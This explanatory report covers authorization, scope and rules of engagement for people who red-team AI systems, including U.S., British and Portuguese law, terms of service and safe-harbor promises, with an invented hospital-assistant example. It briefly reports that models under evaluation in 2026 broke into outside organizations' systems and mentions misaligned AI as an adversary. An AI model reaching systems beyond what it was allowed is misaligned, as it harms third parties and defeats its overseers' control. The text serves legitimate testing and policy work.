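# Rules of engagement and authorization limits for adversarial testers of AI systems

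## Who tests AI systems, and what permission means

Adversarial testing of an AI system means trying to make the system fail in order to find its flaws. A tester might try to get weapon-making instructions out of a chatbot, or to trick an AI agent (a model that can run programs and use other software) into leaking a customer's files. Developers, the companies that make the models, test them this way before and after release. So do deployers, the companies that build the models into products and services, as well as governments, universities and people working alone. By July 2024 every major developer claimed to do some form of adversarial testing, according to *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety.

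A tester at work is hard for the company to tell from an attacker, because both send requests that the usage policy forbids and both may probe the computers around the model. They differ in purpose and permission. A tester needs authorization, which is permission to do specified things to a specified system, given by someone entitled to give it. The scope of the test is the systems, methods, flaws and dates that the permission covers. The rules of engagement are the written permissions and constraints that both sides agree to before the test begins.

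The practice is usually called red teaming, a term from security, where a red team is a group authorized to imitate an adversary's attack on an organization. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) noted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI researchers borrowed the term for a broader search for flaws, and applied it to outsiders who may or may not have anyone's explicit consent. Because only the older meaning implies permission, two people can both speak of "red teaming a model" and disagree about whether the testers needed it.

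### The kinds of tester

Testers differ in how much of the system they see, who pays them and what they may publish. The table shows the usual pattern, though individual agreements vary.

| Tester | Access | Pay | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red team | Unreleased models and internal systems, as the job requires | Salary | The employer decides |
| Contracted firm | The accounts and systems named in the contract | Fee | Little, under a nondisclosure agreement |
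| Bug bounty hunter | The public product, or whatever the published rules open up | A reward for each flaw that qualifies | Depends on the program's disclosure rules |
| Independent researcher | The public product, through an ordinary account | Usually none from the developer | No prior approval, but a risk of suspension or a lawsuit |
| External evaluator | Often a model before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Fee or free use of the model, which some decline | After the developer's review |
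| Embedded assessor | Employee-like access to systems, staff and documents, within an agreed scope | Depends on the agreement | Publishes its own findings, subject to redaction |

Companies have long had to choose between employees and a hired firm to test their computer security. Outsiders bring a fresh view, but letting them in creates a risk. In *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a manual that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued for federal agencies, Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) advised organizations to vet outside firms and make them carry some of that risk, which can mean paying for damage they cause. A small internal team will struggle to avoid another problem they warned about, the conflict of interest that arises when the person who tests a system is responsible for fixing what the test finds.

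A bug bounty hunter may never deal with the person who gave permission. The company publishes its rules as a standing offer, and anyone who follows them has permission to test and a claim to payment for flaws that qualify. The hunter often has only the published text to work from, so a vague rule does more harm there than in a contract between parties who can ask each other what it means.

Independent researchers often have less than that. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues wrote that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most of the sensitive flaws, and that some companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. They also wrote that researchers held back findings or chose milder problems (text rather than images, for instance) for fear of the consequences. The terms of service were public, but the evidence for these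 effects on researchers comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues, who had a stake in the answer. Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbor, a company's promise not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith.

External evaluators work under an agreement with the developer. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes OpenAI's terms. Evaluators get early versions of a model and, when the evaluation requires it, a version with fewer safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account enforcement that limit misuse. Some also read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI offers all of them money or credits, and payment never depends on the results. Evaluators sign nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI uses the term "red teaming" only for work that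 stress-tests particular safeguards. It uses "expert probing" for work such as asking biologists to judge how far a model could help a novice, and it has given those experts a model trained to answer any request, however harmful. Red teaming and expert probing need different permissions, even when the same person does both.

Independent evaluators have since gained deeper access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit evaluator METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had gone further and begun giving a METR team employee-like access, an arrangement known as an embedded assessment.

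Testers with more access to a system tend to have less freedom to publish. An independent researcher can publish without asking anyone but sees only what a customer sees, while a contracted firm sees more but needs permission to publish. Embedded assessment is an attempt to provide both access and freedom to publish. Working outside the company doesn't make a tester independent of it. The AI Research Center points out in *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* that funding, access restrictions, nondisclosure terms and reliance on the developer's own information can all shape an outsider's work. The Center wants the rules of engagement to disclose who chose the evaluators, who pays them and who controls publication.

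### Authorization and rules of engagement

An engineer who likes a researcher's project can authorize it only if the company has given that engineer the power to do so. Permission to test whether a chatbot refuses bad requests does not extend to testing the server it runs on. Security testers learned to put in writing who authorized a test and what it covers long before chatbots existed, and the 2008 NIST manual SP 800-115 remains a standard account of what to include. It is guidance for US federal agencies, and other organizations may use it voluntarily.

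Scarfone and colleagues define rules of engagement as detailed guidelines and constraints, set before the test, that give the team "authority to conduct defined activities without the need for additional permissions". Like an assessment plan, rules of engagement set out the systems, methods and logistics of a test, but they also authorize acts that the organization's policies normally prohibit, such as attacking a system to compromise it. Without that authority, the staff running a penetration test, which imitates a real break-in, would violate company policy.

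The template in the manual has seven parts:

- an introduction giving the purpose, the scope, the assumptions on both sides and the risks;
- logistics, including the names of everyone involved, the schedule, the places testers may work from and the equipment they will use;
- a communication plan, with criteria for halting the test and a process for resuming it;
- the target systems, with an "exclude list" of systems that testers must leave alone;
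- the activities allowed and not allowed, and the handling of data;
- the reports due, and how often;
- a signature page, for at least the leader of the test team and the organization's senior management.

Rules of engagement should state prohibited activities in a way that leaves "no room for interpretation". If a payroll database is too important to risk, its name and network address go on the exclude list. Testers declare the addresses of their own machines so that administrators can tell the test from a real attack. If part of the target sits on someone else's network, that network's owner usually has to consent in writing as well, and much the same applies to a machine that several organizations share.

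The manual also covers covert testing, which is kept secret from most of the staff, including the information technology department, but is done with upper management's full knowledge and permission. A test can therefore be authorized without the defenders knowing about it, as long as the people entitled to authorize it do. For tests of physical security, Scarfone and colleagues recommend a signed form that testers can show to guards or police who stop them.

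Permission also has to cover unexpected situations. Testers follow the rules unless the original signatory or the person in command gives them specific permission to deviate, normally in writing. If a question about scope comes up during the test, they meet with the organization's contact to settle it. If an incident occurs, the manual recommends that they stop testing until the organization has dealt with it and approved a restart, although in many cases only work on the affected systems needs to pause. These provisions guard against scope creep, in which a test or the testers' access grows beyond what both sides agreed to.

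### What AI changes

Scarfone and colleagues wrote about networks, where the typical target has a network address, the typical flaw gives an attacker access, and a person carries out the attack by hand. AI systems differ to some degree on all three points.

AI systems can have more kinds of flaws than those traditional red teams look for. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that traditional red teams worry mainly about harm to an organization, such as lost money or reputation, whereas an AI system can also harm the mental health of the person using it or help that person hurt someone else. The language used to define permitted testing has not kept up. In 2022 the US Department of Justice defined good-faith security research as testing for a security flaw or vulnerability in a way designed to avoid harm. Longpre and colleagues had to broaden that definition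 to include any unwanted behavior that a company's usage policy disallows. A chatbot that encourages self-harm may have no security flaw, so permission limited to security flaws would not cover the person testing it.

The output of a test can also be dangerous in itself. A penetration tester who gets into a database can stop there and report the flaw, but someone testing whether an image model will produce abusive pictures may end up with abusive pictures. Ofcom gives the example of child sexual abuse material. Making or possessing it was a crime under UK law as it stood in July 2024, so a firm could not test directly for it without risking prosecution. The developer's permission could not protect the firm, because a developer cannot waive criminal law. Legal material can still distress the people who have to look at it, and Sinha and colleagues advise red teams to limit that exposure and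 provide recovery services.

A third difficulty is that the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. Behavior also changes with the model version, hidden instructions, connected tools and randomness settings. Because "the model" is rarely a precise enough name for the target, the AI Research Center says the rules of engagement should record all of these, along with the date of access and whether the test environment matches the system the institution means to use. Even a well-documented result supports only a limited claim. A successful attack shows that a failure is possible under the tested conditions, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it, and an unsuccessful attack shows only that these testers did not succeed. The Center cites a NIST pilot from the winter of 2024–25 in which 51 red teamers tried to make AI applications reveal prohibited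 information, and NIST stated that the exercise was not designed to mimic real-world use.

An AI system often has several owners. A customer-service assistant may combine one company's model, a second's application, a third's cloud servers and a fourth's search tool. Scarfone and colleagues treated written consent from the owner of a third-party network as a special case, but it can be the normal case for AI products. The Center argues that testers should never have to infer whether they may touch production services, create accounts, submit personal data or use outside tools.

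The largest departure is that the system under test can act. An agent given a goal and an internet connection may reach systems that no tester chose to access. Sinha and colleagues describe a threat model in which the software is the adversary, and compare it to an employee who turns on the firm. They judged in 2025 that misaligned systems, those acting against their developers' intentions, appeared to pose very little risk so far or showed the problem only in artificial scenarios. That judgment is already out of date, because in 2026 models under evaluation broke into the systems of outside organizations. Since a model cannot sign the rules of engagement, whoever does sign is responsible for which systems it reaches. The stop conditions, and the name of the person with power to invoke them, therefore matter more than they did in 2008.

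### The argument over the cybersecurity model

People disagree about how much of the older practice should carry over. Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that AI red teaming is a specialized form of cyber red teaming and that the two communities should merge. An attacker takes the easiest way into a system, whether through the model or the software around it, so a team that tests only one of them is not imitating a real adversary. They also cite a review in which none of the 69 papers on cyber red teams noted an attack on an AI component, and none of the 99 papers on AI red teams reported a pre-engagement stage, when a cyber team and its host would settle the rules of engagement. The review covers only what the papers reported, and an academic probing a public chatbot may have had no host to negotiate with. Still, the absence of that stage from all 99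 papers suggests that AI testers had not adopted the practice.

Under the merger, the host organization would define the scope, grant reasonable legal protection to good-faith testers and permit publication after a grace period. The red team would stay within that scope and report its findings responsibly. Sinha and colleagues blame weak coordination for failures such as the handling of a flaw that let researchers extract training data. OpenAI patched the flaw after the researchers disclosed it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

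Their opponents, as Sinha and colleagues summarize them, consider AI fundamentally different from ordinary software. They want separate centers for disclosing AI flaws and separate bug bounties with their own rules, and they fear that a cybersecurity framework would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. The other side replies that cyber red teaming has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud computing and connected household devices while keeping its basic structure.

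Flaws that nobody can fix are harder to handle. In ordinary security, a tester reports a hole, the company often closes it with a small code change, and the tester publishes. Many well-known AI weaknesses can't be repaired this way. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool an image classifier, for over a decade with little progress. Sinha and colleagues answer that security has dealt with unfixable flaws before, such as the processor weakness Spectre, by adding layers of defense around them. But they also accept that disclosure may need longer timelines and more parties. In effect, they concede that the rules need rewriting, even if the institution stays the same.

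The AI Research Center takes a middle position. It borrows explicit authorization, bounded targets, escalation paths and accountable owners from cybersecurity, but drops the assumption that the security team alone should write the rules, because the harm may lie in discrimination or false authority, which security specialists are poorly placed to judge. On permission, this seems the better reading of the evidence, and it is close to Sinha and colleagues' recommendation that red teams consult psychologists, chemists or virologists about harms outside their expertise. Even the advocates of separate AI bounties want those bounties to have rules. The disagreement is mostly over who drafts the rules and what they must list.

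The Center concedes that detailed rules can also make a test predictable if they dictate every prompt. It proposes fixing the target, the authority, the safety boundary and the conditions for stopping, and leaving the choice of attack within those limits to the tester.

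## Finding out who can give permission

This section and later ones use an invented example. A hospital group has built an assistant that answers patients' messages. The assistant runs on a developer's model, which the group rents through a cloud host. It can read an appointments system that a software company runs for the group and several independent clinics. The group hires a security firm to test whether the assistant will give dangerous medical advice or reveal one patient's appointments to another.

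The firm can start by following a single message through the system. A tester posing as a patient types a question into the hospital's app. The app adds hidden instructions and sends the text to the cloud host, where the developer's model processes it. The model may then request a list of appointments, which the software company's computers supply, and the app shows the tester a reply. For each step, the firm asks who controls the computer, whose data it holds and which contract governs its use. Any person or organization identified this way may have to consent.

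| Party | What it can authorize | What it cannot authorize |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | Attacks on its own app, hidden instructions and settings; test accounts with invented patients | Attacks on computers that other companies run; breaches of the developer's terms |
| Model developer | Prompts that its usage policy normally forbids | Access to patient records or to the host's servers |
| Cloud host | Tests of the servers and services it rents to the group | Tests that touch its other customers; forbidden prompts, unless its contract with the developer allows them |
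| Appointments company | Tests of its software, preferably on a copy | Access to records that belong to the clinics |
| Independent clinics | Access to their own records in the shared system, as far as privacy law allows | Access to anyone else's records |
| Supplier of any AI tool the firm attacks with | Use of that tool for the test | Access to any of the systems above |

The table leaves out the patients because the firm can use invented records instead of asking thousands of real people for permission. If the firm needed real records, the hospital could show them only if health-privacy law allowed it, and a signature from the hospital would not be enough.

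None of these parties can pass on a permission it doesn't have. If the hospital tells the firm that its contract with the developer allows testing, the firm should ask to read the clause, since it may cover only the hospital's staff and not contractors, or only the app and not the underlying model. Inside the hospital, too, the manager who runs the assistant may have a budget for testing but no authority to permit an attack, which is one reason the NIST manual calls for a signature from senior management.

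### The Iowa courthouse case

A client can be wrong about its own authority, or at least have it disputed. In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the security firm Coalfire to test its computers and buildings. De Mercurio and Wynn (2026), the two Coalfire employees who did the physical testing, wrote in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that the client had authorized it at five locations. That September they set off an alarm in the Dallas County Courthouse. Their lawyer, Diaz (2026), wrote in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that six officers from two agencies checked their story and told them they were free to go. Sheriff Chad Leonard then arrived and sent them to jail.

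Leonard insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorize such work, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). The county charged the men with felony burglary, reduced the charge to trespassing in October and dropped it before the trial, according to Business Record's *Dallas County drops charges against pentesting employees testing courthouse security*. The client, the State Court Administration, acknowledged in a statement of September 18, 2019 that the arrests took place during a security testing exercise. Security Boulevard's *The Beans Shall We Say Have Been Spilt* (2019) reprinted the statement. Diaz complains that the Judicial Branch nevertheless did its best to distance itself from the two men, and that immunity granted by the legislature kept it out of court. On January 21, 2026, the county and Leonard agreed to pay $600,000 to end the testers' lawsuit.

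Neither the settlement nor the dropped charges resolved whether a state court system can permit a break-in at a building that a county sheriff claims to control. De Mercurio and Wynn regard the settlement as confirmation that their work was authorized, but it is an agreement between the parties. Diaz, who is not neutral, blames a "turf war" between the sheriff and the Judicial Branch.

Secrecy made the dispute more likely. The Judicial Branch wanted to keep the test secret from law enforcement so that it would be realistic. The NIST manual allows this if the people entitled to authorize the test know about it. If the sheriff was one of those people, somebody should have told him. The hospital's firm runs a similar risk with the appointments company, and it would do better to get that company's signature beforehand than to argue afterwards that the hospital's was enough.

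### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The first legal concern for a tester in the United States who lacks the right consent is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Act covers people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the authorization they have, and some victims can also sue under it. For years, courts disagreed about whether the Act covered people who used a valid login for purposes the owner prohibited.

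The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database he was entitled to use. The Court held that this did not violate the Act. A person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases, and a bad motive does not make permitted access a crime. The Court left open whether a contract or written policy can put part of a computer off limits, or whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can do so.

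The following year, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Its new instructions cover several situations that the ruling had raised, according to Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research*. To qualify, a tester must take care to avoid harm, access the computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, and use the results primarily to make that kind of product or its users safer. Someone who finds flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify, even if they call it research.

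The department also tells prosecutors not to bring charges merely because someone violated an access restriction in terms of service. It wants them to concentrate on people who had no authorization at all and people who knowingly went from a part of a computer they were allowed to use into a part they were not. Its example is a person with one email account who reads other users' email. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before they charge anyone, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General if they want to go ahead against the specialists' advice.

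Suppose the hospital's firm never asked the appointments company, and a tester gets the assistant to display records from one of the clinics. This looks much like the email example. The hospital's contract would help show good faith, and a federal prosecutor following the policy would probably not charge the tester. The appointments company might still sue because, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, the policy has no effect on civil claims under the Act. The policy also does not bind state prosecutors, so it would not have prevented the burglary charges in Iowa.

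The department can also change the policy without asking Congress. Its 2022 announcement is now in an online archive, under a general warning that the contents may be outdated. However, CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, published four years later, still treated the policy as the one researchers work under.

### Why research on AI behavior may fall outside the policy

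The Justice Department's exception covers only security research, and a prosecutor could decide that testing a model for ethnic bias in its medical advice doesn't qualify. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy share her concern about tests for inaccuracy, discrimination, toxic language and synthetic intimate images. After a copyright decision in October 2024, they noted that the department was exploring protection for people who disclose AI flaws. HackerOne had also pressed the department for guidance, but none had come by the time of CyberScoop's report, so the company was building an industry framework.

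How much the missing exception matters depends on how the researcher gets access. Someone who signs in to their own account and compares the assistant's answers to patients with different names has not entered any part of a computer that is off limits to them. After *Van Buren* there is probably nothing to charge, so the missing exception does little harm. The risk is greater if the company suspends the account and the researcher opens another, because a prosecutor could then argue that the researcher had no authorization at all. A researcher who was studying bias could not easily reply that the work was security research.

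### Copyright law and the 2024 decision

Copyright law can also restrict testing, even when the tester doesn't intend to copy anything. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, Section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids bypassing the technical locks on a copyrighted work. Software counts as a copyrighted work, so breaking a program's encryption to inspect it can violate the section. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's advice, grants temporary exemptions, one of which covers security research.

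AI researchers petitioned for their own exemption to cover research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. The Librarian refused it in October 2024, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. The Justice Department and some members of Congress had called for specific protections for such research, and NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office must consult, also favored enabling it.

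The Copyright Office's reasons for refusing the exemption were better for researchers than the refusal itself. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that the Office saw no need for an exemption partly because section 1201 does not apply to several common methods. These include prompting a model to ignore its restrictions (jailbreaking), opening new accounts after a ban, and getting around limits on how quickly a user can send requests. Geiger and Chopra have an interest in the matter, since they write in support of the Hacking Policy Council, which had asked for this clarification. They nonetheless call the lack of an exemption "the bad news".

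If a company threatens to sue a researcher under section 1201 over a jailbreak, the researcher can now cite the Copyright Office's reasoning. This is weaker protection than an exemption, because a court could read the section differently. The reasoning also doesn't help researchers who have to break encryption or copy protection to study something other than security. It concerns only section 1201, so opening a new account after a ban may still cause legal trouble under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The hospital's firm can largely ignore section 1201 as long as its testers only send messages to the assistant, but it would need legal advice before decrypting a copy of the appointments software to inspect it.

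The next round has begun. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the head of the office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew opposition and will get a fuller review. That would keep the exemption for security research in place until October 2030. The office has grouped the medical device question and the proposals for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until December 7, 2026, to submit their evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. Any exemption granted would apply for three years from October 2027, so AI researchers have to work with the 2024 decision until then.

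### Britain and Portugal

British law is stricter on testers. The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes unauthorized access an offense in itself, and a tester who meant well has no special defense. Access is unauthorized if the person neither controls access to the program or data nor has consent from somebody who does. A firm working for a British hospital would therefore need much the same list of consents, and mistakes in it would matter more.

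Campaigners have spent years trying to add a defense for researchers to the Act. In a committee debate on February 24, 2026, the opposition proposed requiring the government to review the need for one within 12 months of a cybersecurity bill becoming law, as TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records. CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News* reports that the members withdrew their amendments after a minister gave them assurances. In May the government promised to rewrite the Act as part of a National Security Bill. It had not yet published a draft, according to The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul*.

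A week later, people briefed on the plan told a reporter that it would help very few researchers. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, the defense would apply only to scanning systems that face the internet. Researchers would have to do the work personally and stop when they found a vulnerability, before confirming that it was real. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify, and about 300 people then held that accreditation. The government apparently fears that a broad defense would give criminals legal cover. Industry groups reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws, and that none has reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals as a result.

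An AI tester would gain almost nothing from such a defense. Talking to a medical chatbot is not scanning, and a tester who has to stop at the first bad answer can establish little from a single conversation. The Record also found that the plan did not address AI agents, so it was unclear whether a test run by an agent would count as the researcher's personal work. The Home Office replied that it was still refining the proposal. In the meantime, researchers depend on prosecutors' discretion. One researcher who had entered a criminal's network during an investigation raised the matter with a senior police officer, who said not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Other researchers objected that they could not get professional insurance based on that assurance.

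Portugal's Decree-Law 125/2025, published on December 4, 2025, includes an article that changes the country's cybercrime law to protect people who help identify vulnerabilities in good faith, as HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research* explains. CIBERIA's *New Cybersecurity Law in Portugal* gives April 3, 2026, as the date the decree-law takes effect.

Portugal's law lets researchers do only what is needed to detect a flaw, without disrupting the service or altering data, and bars them from using phishing, password theft or malware. Cybersecurity Help's *Portugal updates legislation to protect ethical security research* adds that the law also protects research done with the owner's consent, if the researcher reports the findings to the national cybersecurity center. A firm that has signed a nondisclosure agreement would need the agreement to allow that report. Researchers must also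 tell the system's owner and the data protection regulator what they found, keep it from everyone else, and delete the data within 10 days of the repair, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*. Germany's justice ministry proposed a similar law in November 2024.

Portugal's law, like the American charging policy, protects the search for vulnerabilities. A tester who gets the assistant to leak a stranger's appointments has a good claim to have found one, but it is much less clear that bad advice about chest pain counts as a vulnerability.

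### Terms of service

A tester can break a contract without breaking any law. Anyone who opens an account with a developer accepts its terms of service, and normally a usage policy that lists forbidden uses. Longpre and colleagues explain that breaking the usage policy also breaks the terms of service, so the developer can close the account or take legal action. They point out that people can use a search engine without an account, whereas the prominent AI models require one. This gives developers more control over who studies their products.

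The forbidden requests are often the ones a tester needs to make. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by six of the researchers behind the safe harbor proposal, reported that company policies did not allow researchers to jailbreak OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, even to assess threats to US national security. None of the seven developers whose policies they reviewed offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Companies revise their terms often, and some now promise not to sue over certain kinds of testing, so a tester has to check the version in force at the time of the test. Companies have a reason to keep the bans broad, since the same terms also deter people who want to misuse the model. Longpre and colleagues accept this, but object that the bans make no allowance for good faith.

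When a developer does invite outside testing, the invitation may cover only security. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop quotes it, covers testing "for the sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability. Researchers may take only the steps "minimally required to reasonably prove" that the vulnerability exists, and may not tell others about it without notice from the company. Those conditions suit someone who has found a way into a server, but are an awkward fit for someone who wants to send a chatbot several thousand questions to measure how often it gives dangerous medical advice, because one bad answer would prove that the problem exists and any further questions would exceed the minimum.

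The hospital's firm has a second set of terms to read if it uses another company's model to plan its attacks, because that company may refuse the work even though every owner in the table has agreed to it. Disclose.io (2026), in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, examined ten bills on advanced AI from seven US states, four of which had become law. None makes researchers liable for anything or gives them a safe harbor. The bills place duties on large developers. Michigan's, for example, would have them plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", and its definition covers such an attack whether or not the target's owner agreed to it. The thresholds are far above the harm any ordinary test would cause. Michigan's bill counts only a risk that could kill or seriously injure over 100 people, or do over $1 billion in damage. The four enacted laws use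 the same figure for damage but set the threshold for casualties at more than 50, and a New Jersey bill sets its threshold at 25 deaths. But Disclose.io expects developers to comply by restricting the abilities that could in theory lead to such a disaster, and security testers use those same abilities.

That is a prediction about how companies will behave, and Disclose.io labels it an inference. Developers were already refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills. Connecticut's law comes closest to a remedy because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorization or beyond what the owner granted. An authorized test therefore falls outside the definition, although the developer can still treat it as misuse.

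The most likely penalty for the hospital is a suspended account. The assistant reaches the model through an account in the hospital's name. If the developer detected a burst of forbidden prompts and suspended that account, the assistant would stop answering real patients. The firm should therefore get the developer's written permission before it starts and ask for a separate test account.

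## Safe harbor promises and their limits

The hospital's firm can ask the developer for written permission because it has a client and a contract. A researcher working alone who wants to know whether the same assistant gives dangerous advice often has nobody to ask. The nearest substitute is a safe harbor that the developer has published for anyone who meets its conditions.

### How a safe harbor works

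A typical safe harbor statement begins by authorizing good-faith research on the company's systems, which would make it hard for the company to argue later that the researcher had no authorization. The company then waives the parts of its terms of service that forbid the research, because an authorized researcher could otherwise still be in breach of contract. It also gives up specific legal claims. GitHub, for example, waives any claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act against people who bypass the technical protections on products in its bug bounty. It also promises not to notify law enforcement about good-faith violations of its policy. Some companies add that they will speak up for a researcher who is sued by someone else.

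Researchers usually have to test only the listed systems, avoid harming users, report what they find and make no threats. Someone who violates these conditions has not necessarily broken the law, but the company is free to sue.

A company could keep all of these promises about lawsuits and still end the research by closing the researcher's account. Longpre and colleagues therefore distinguish a legal safe harbor from a technical one, which is a promise not to penalize the accounts of people doing good-faith research. In a summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, eight of the paper's authors say the penalties that a technical safe harbor should prevent include limits on how quickly a user can send requests.

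### Suspended accounts

By March 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers, and that Midjourney had done so most often. Longpre's team withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check what the researchers had sent to the models or whether the companies had good reason to suspend them.

The paper describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its authors, who investigated whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning, explanation or refund, and the cost of such suspensions soon reaches hundreds of dollars. Opening a new account was difficult because the company also banned credit cards and email addresses. Midjourney then added a warning to its terms of service for users who knowingly infringe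 someone's intellectual property and cost the company money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

Enforcement varied a good deal. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI was often lax in enforcing its usage policy, but many researchers were still nervous about testing its models. Meta's Llama models were popular with researchers partly because anyone could download and run them locally, without an account to lose. However, Llama 2's license ended if someone used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

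This evidence shows that four companies suspended accounts before March 2024. It can't show how common suspensions were, and it would not include people who decided against such research for fear of losing an account.

### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and 22 co-authors asked developers to make both kinds of promise voluntarily. Under the legal one, a company would treat research that followed its disclosure policy as authorized, suspend any conflicting terms of service for that research, and not threaten or bring legal action. The authors argued that lawsuits were a realistic concern because companies had used the same statutes against security researchers. They also cited The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, which OpenAI sought to have dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

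Under the technical promise, a company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts. It would not limit research merely because the results might damage its interests. It would run an access program with independent and timely review of proposals, explain how to appeal a suspension, and reinstate anyone it had penalized for good-faith work.

Researchers would have duties in return. They would:

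- test only the systems in scope;
- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days;
- avoid violating privacy, disrupting services or destroying data;
- stop at once if they came across other people's data, report it and delete every copy.

Both promises would cover any behavior that the company's usage policy forbids, including dangerous medical advice and leaks of patient records.

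Longpre and colleagues wanted legal protection to depend on a researcher's conduct rather than identity. Researchers would not have to apply for it, but if a dispute arose, they would have to justify their work afterwards, in court if necessary. This opens the protection to people without connections, which mattered to the authors because they had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into the company's research programs. But it also means that researchers cannot be certain they are protected while they work, and much depends on who judges them later. For the authors, the most important condition of a legal safe harbor is that the company not have sole discretion over what counts as good faith.

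Reviewing a researcher's conduct after the fact does less to protect account access than to protect against legal action, because automated enforcement can suspend an account long before a court hears the case. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two ways to protect access. In the first, trusted bodies such as universities would approve researchers in advance, issue them access keys, and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already served as this kind of intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. The paper acknowledges that advance approval could fail if a company accepted only a few partners or shut out its critics. The second is an appeals process with published criteria and, ideally, independent reviewers, though researchers would remain locked out while they waited for a decision.

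More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter accompanying the paper, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI had already extended its safe harbor from security to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" in response to an early draft, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope of those phrases somewhat ambiguous. Cohere, another developer, allowed stress testing and adversarial attacks on its models but made no explicit legal promise.

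The idea then spread to policy discussions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security researchers but had not done the same for AI safety research. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended safe harbors for outside evaluators as a way to learn more than companies choose to disclose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommended them for both auditors and safety researchers. These endorsements are not fully independent of the original proposal, since Rishi Bommasani is an author of both reports and of the 2024 paper.

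### HackerOne's statement for AI research

Companies that want to promise safe harbor for AI testing no longer have to draft the text themselves. On January 20, 2026, HackerOne announced a standard text for companies that run bug bounties and disclosure programs on its platform (HackerOne, 2026). It had launched a similar text for security research, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, in November 2022 (HackerOne, 2022). HackerOne makes its money from bounty and disclosure programs, so it has a commercial reason to encourage adoption. It turns on the security text by default for new programs, but companies have to choose the AI text.

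HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* protects people who test an AI system for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", provided they work in a way designed to avoid harm and use the results primarily to make the system or its users safer. The phrase "unintended outcome" covers failures that may not count as vulnerabilities, such as the hospital's assistant telling a patient to ignore chest pain. HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* covers only "a security flaw or vulnerability", wording that closely matches the Justice Department's charging policy. Both leave out unintended outcomes that are not security flaws or vulnerabilities.

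The AI statement is narrower than the security statement in some other respects:

| Point | Security research (2022) | AI research (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | The company waives conflicting restrictions | The company grants an exemption "on a limited basis" |
| Link to the program | The researcher tries in good faith to follow its guidelines | The researcher reports the work while the program is active |
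| Who should benefit | That class of device or service, or its users | That AI system or its users |
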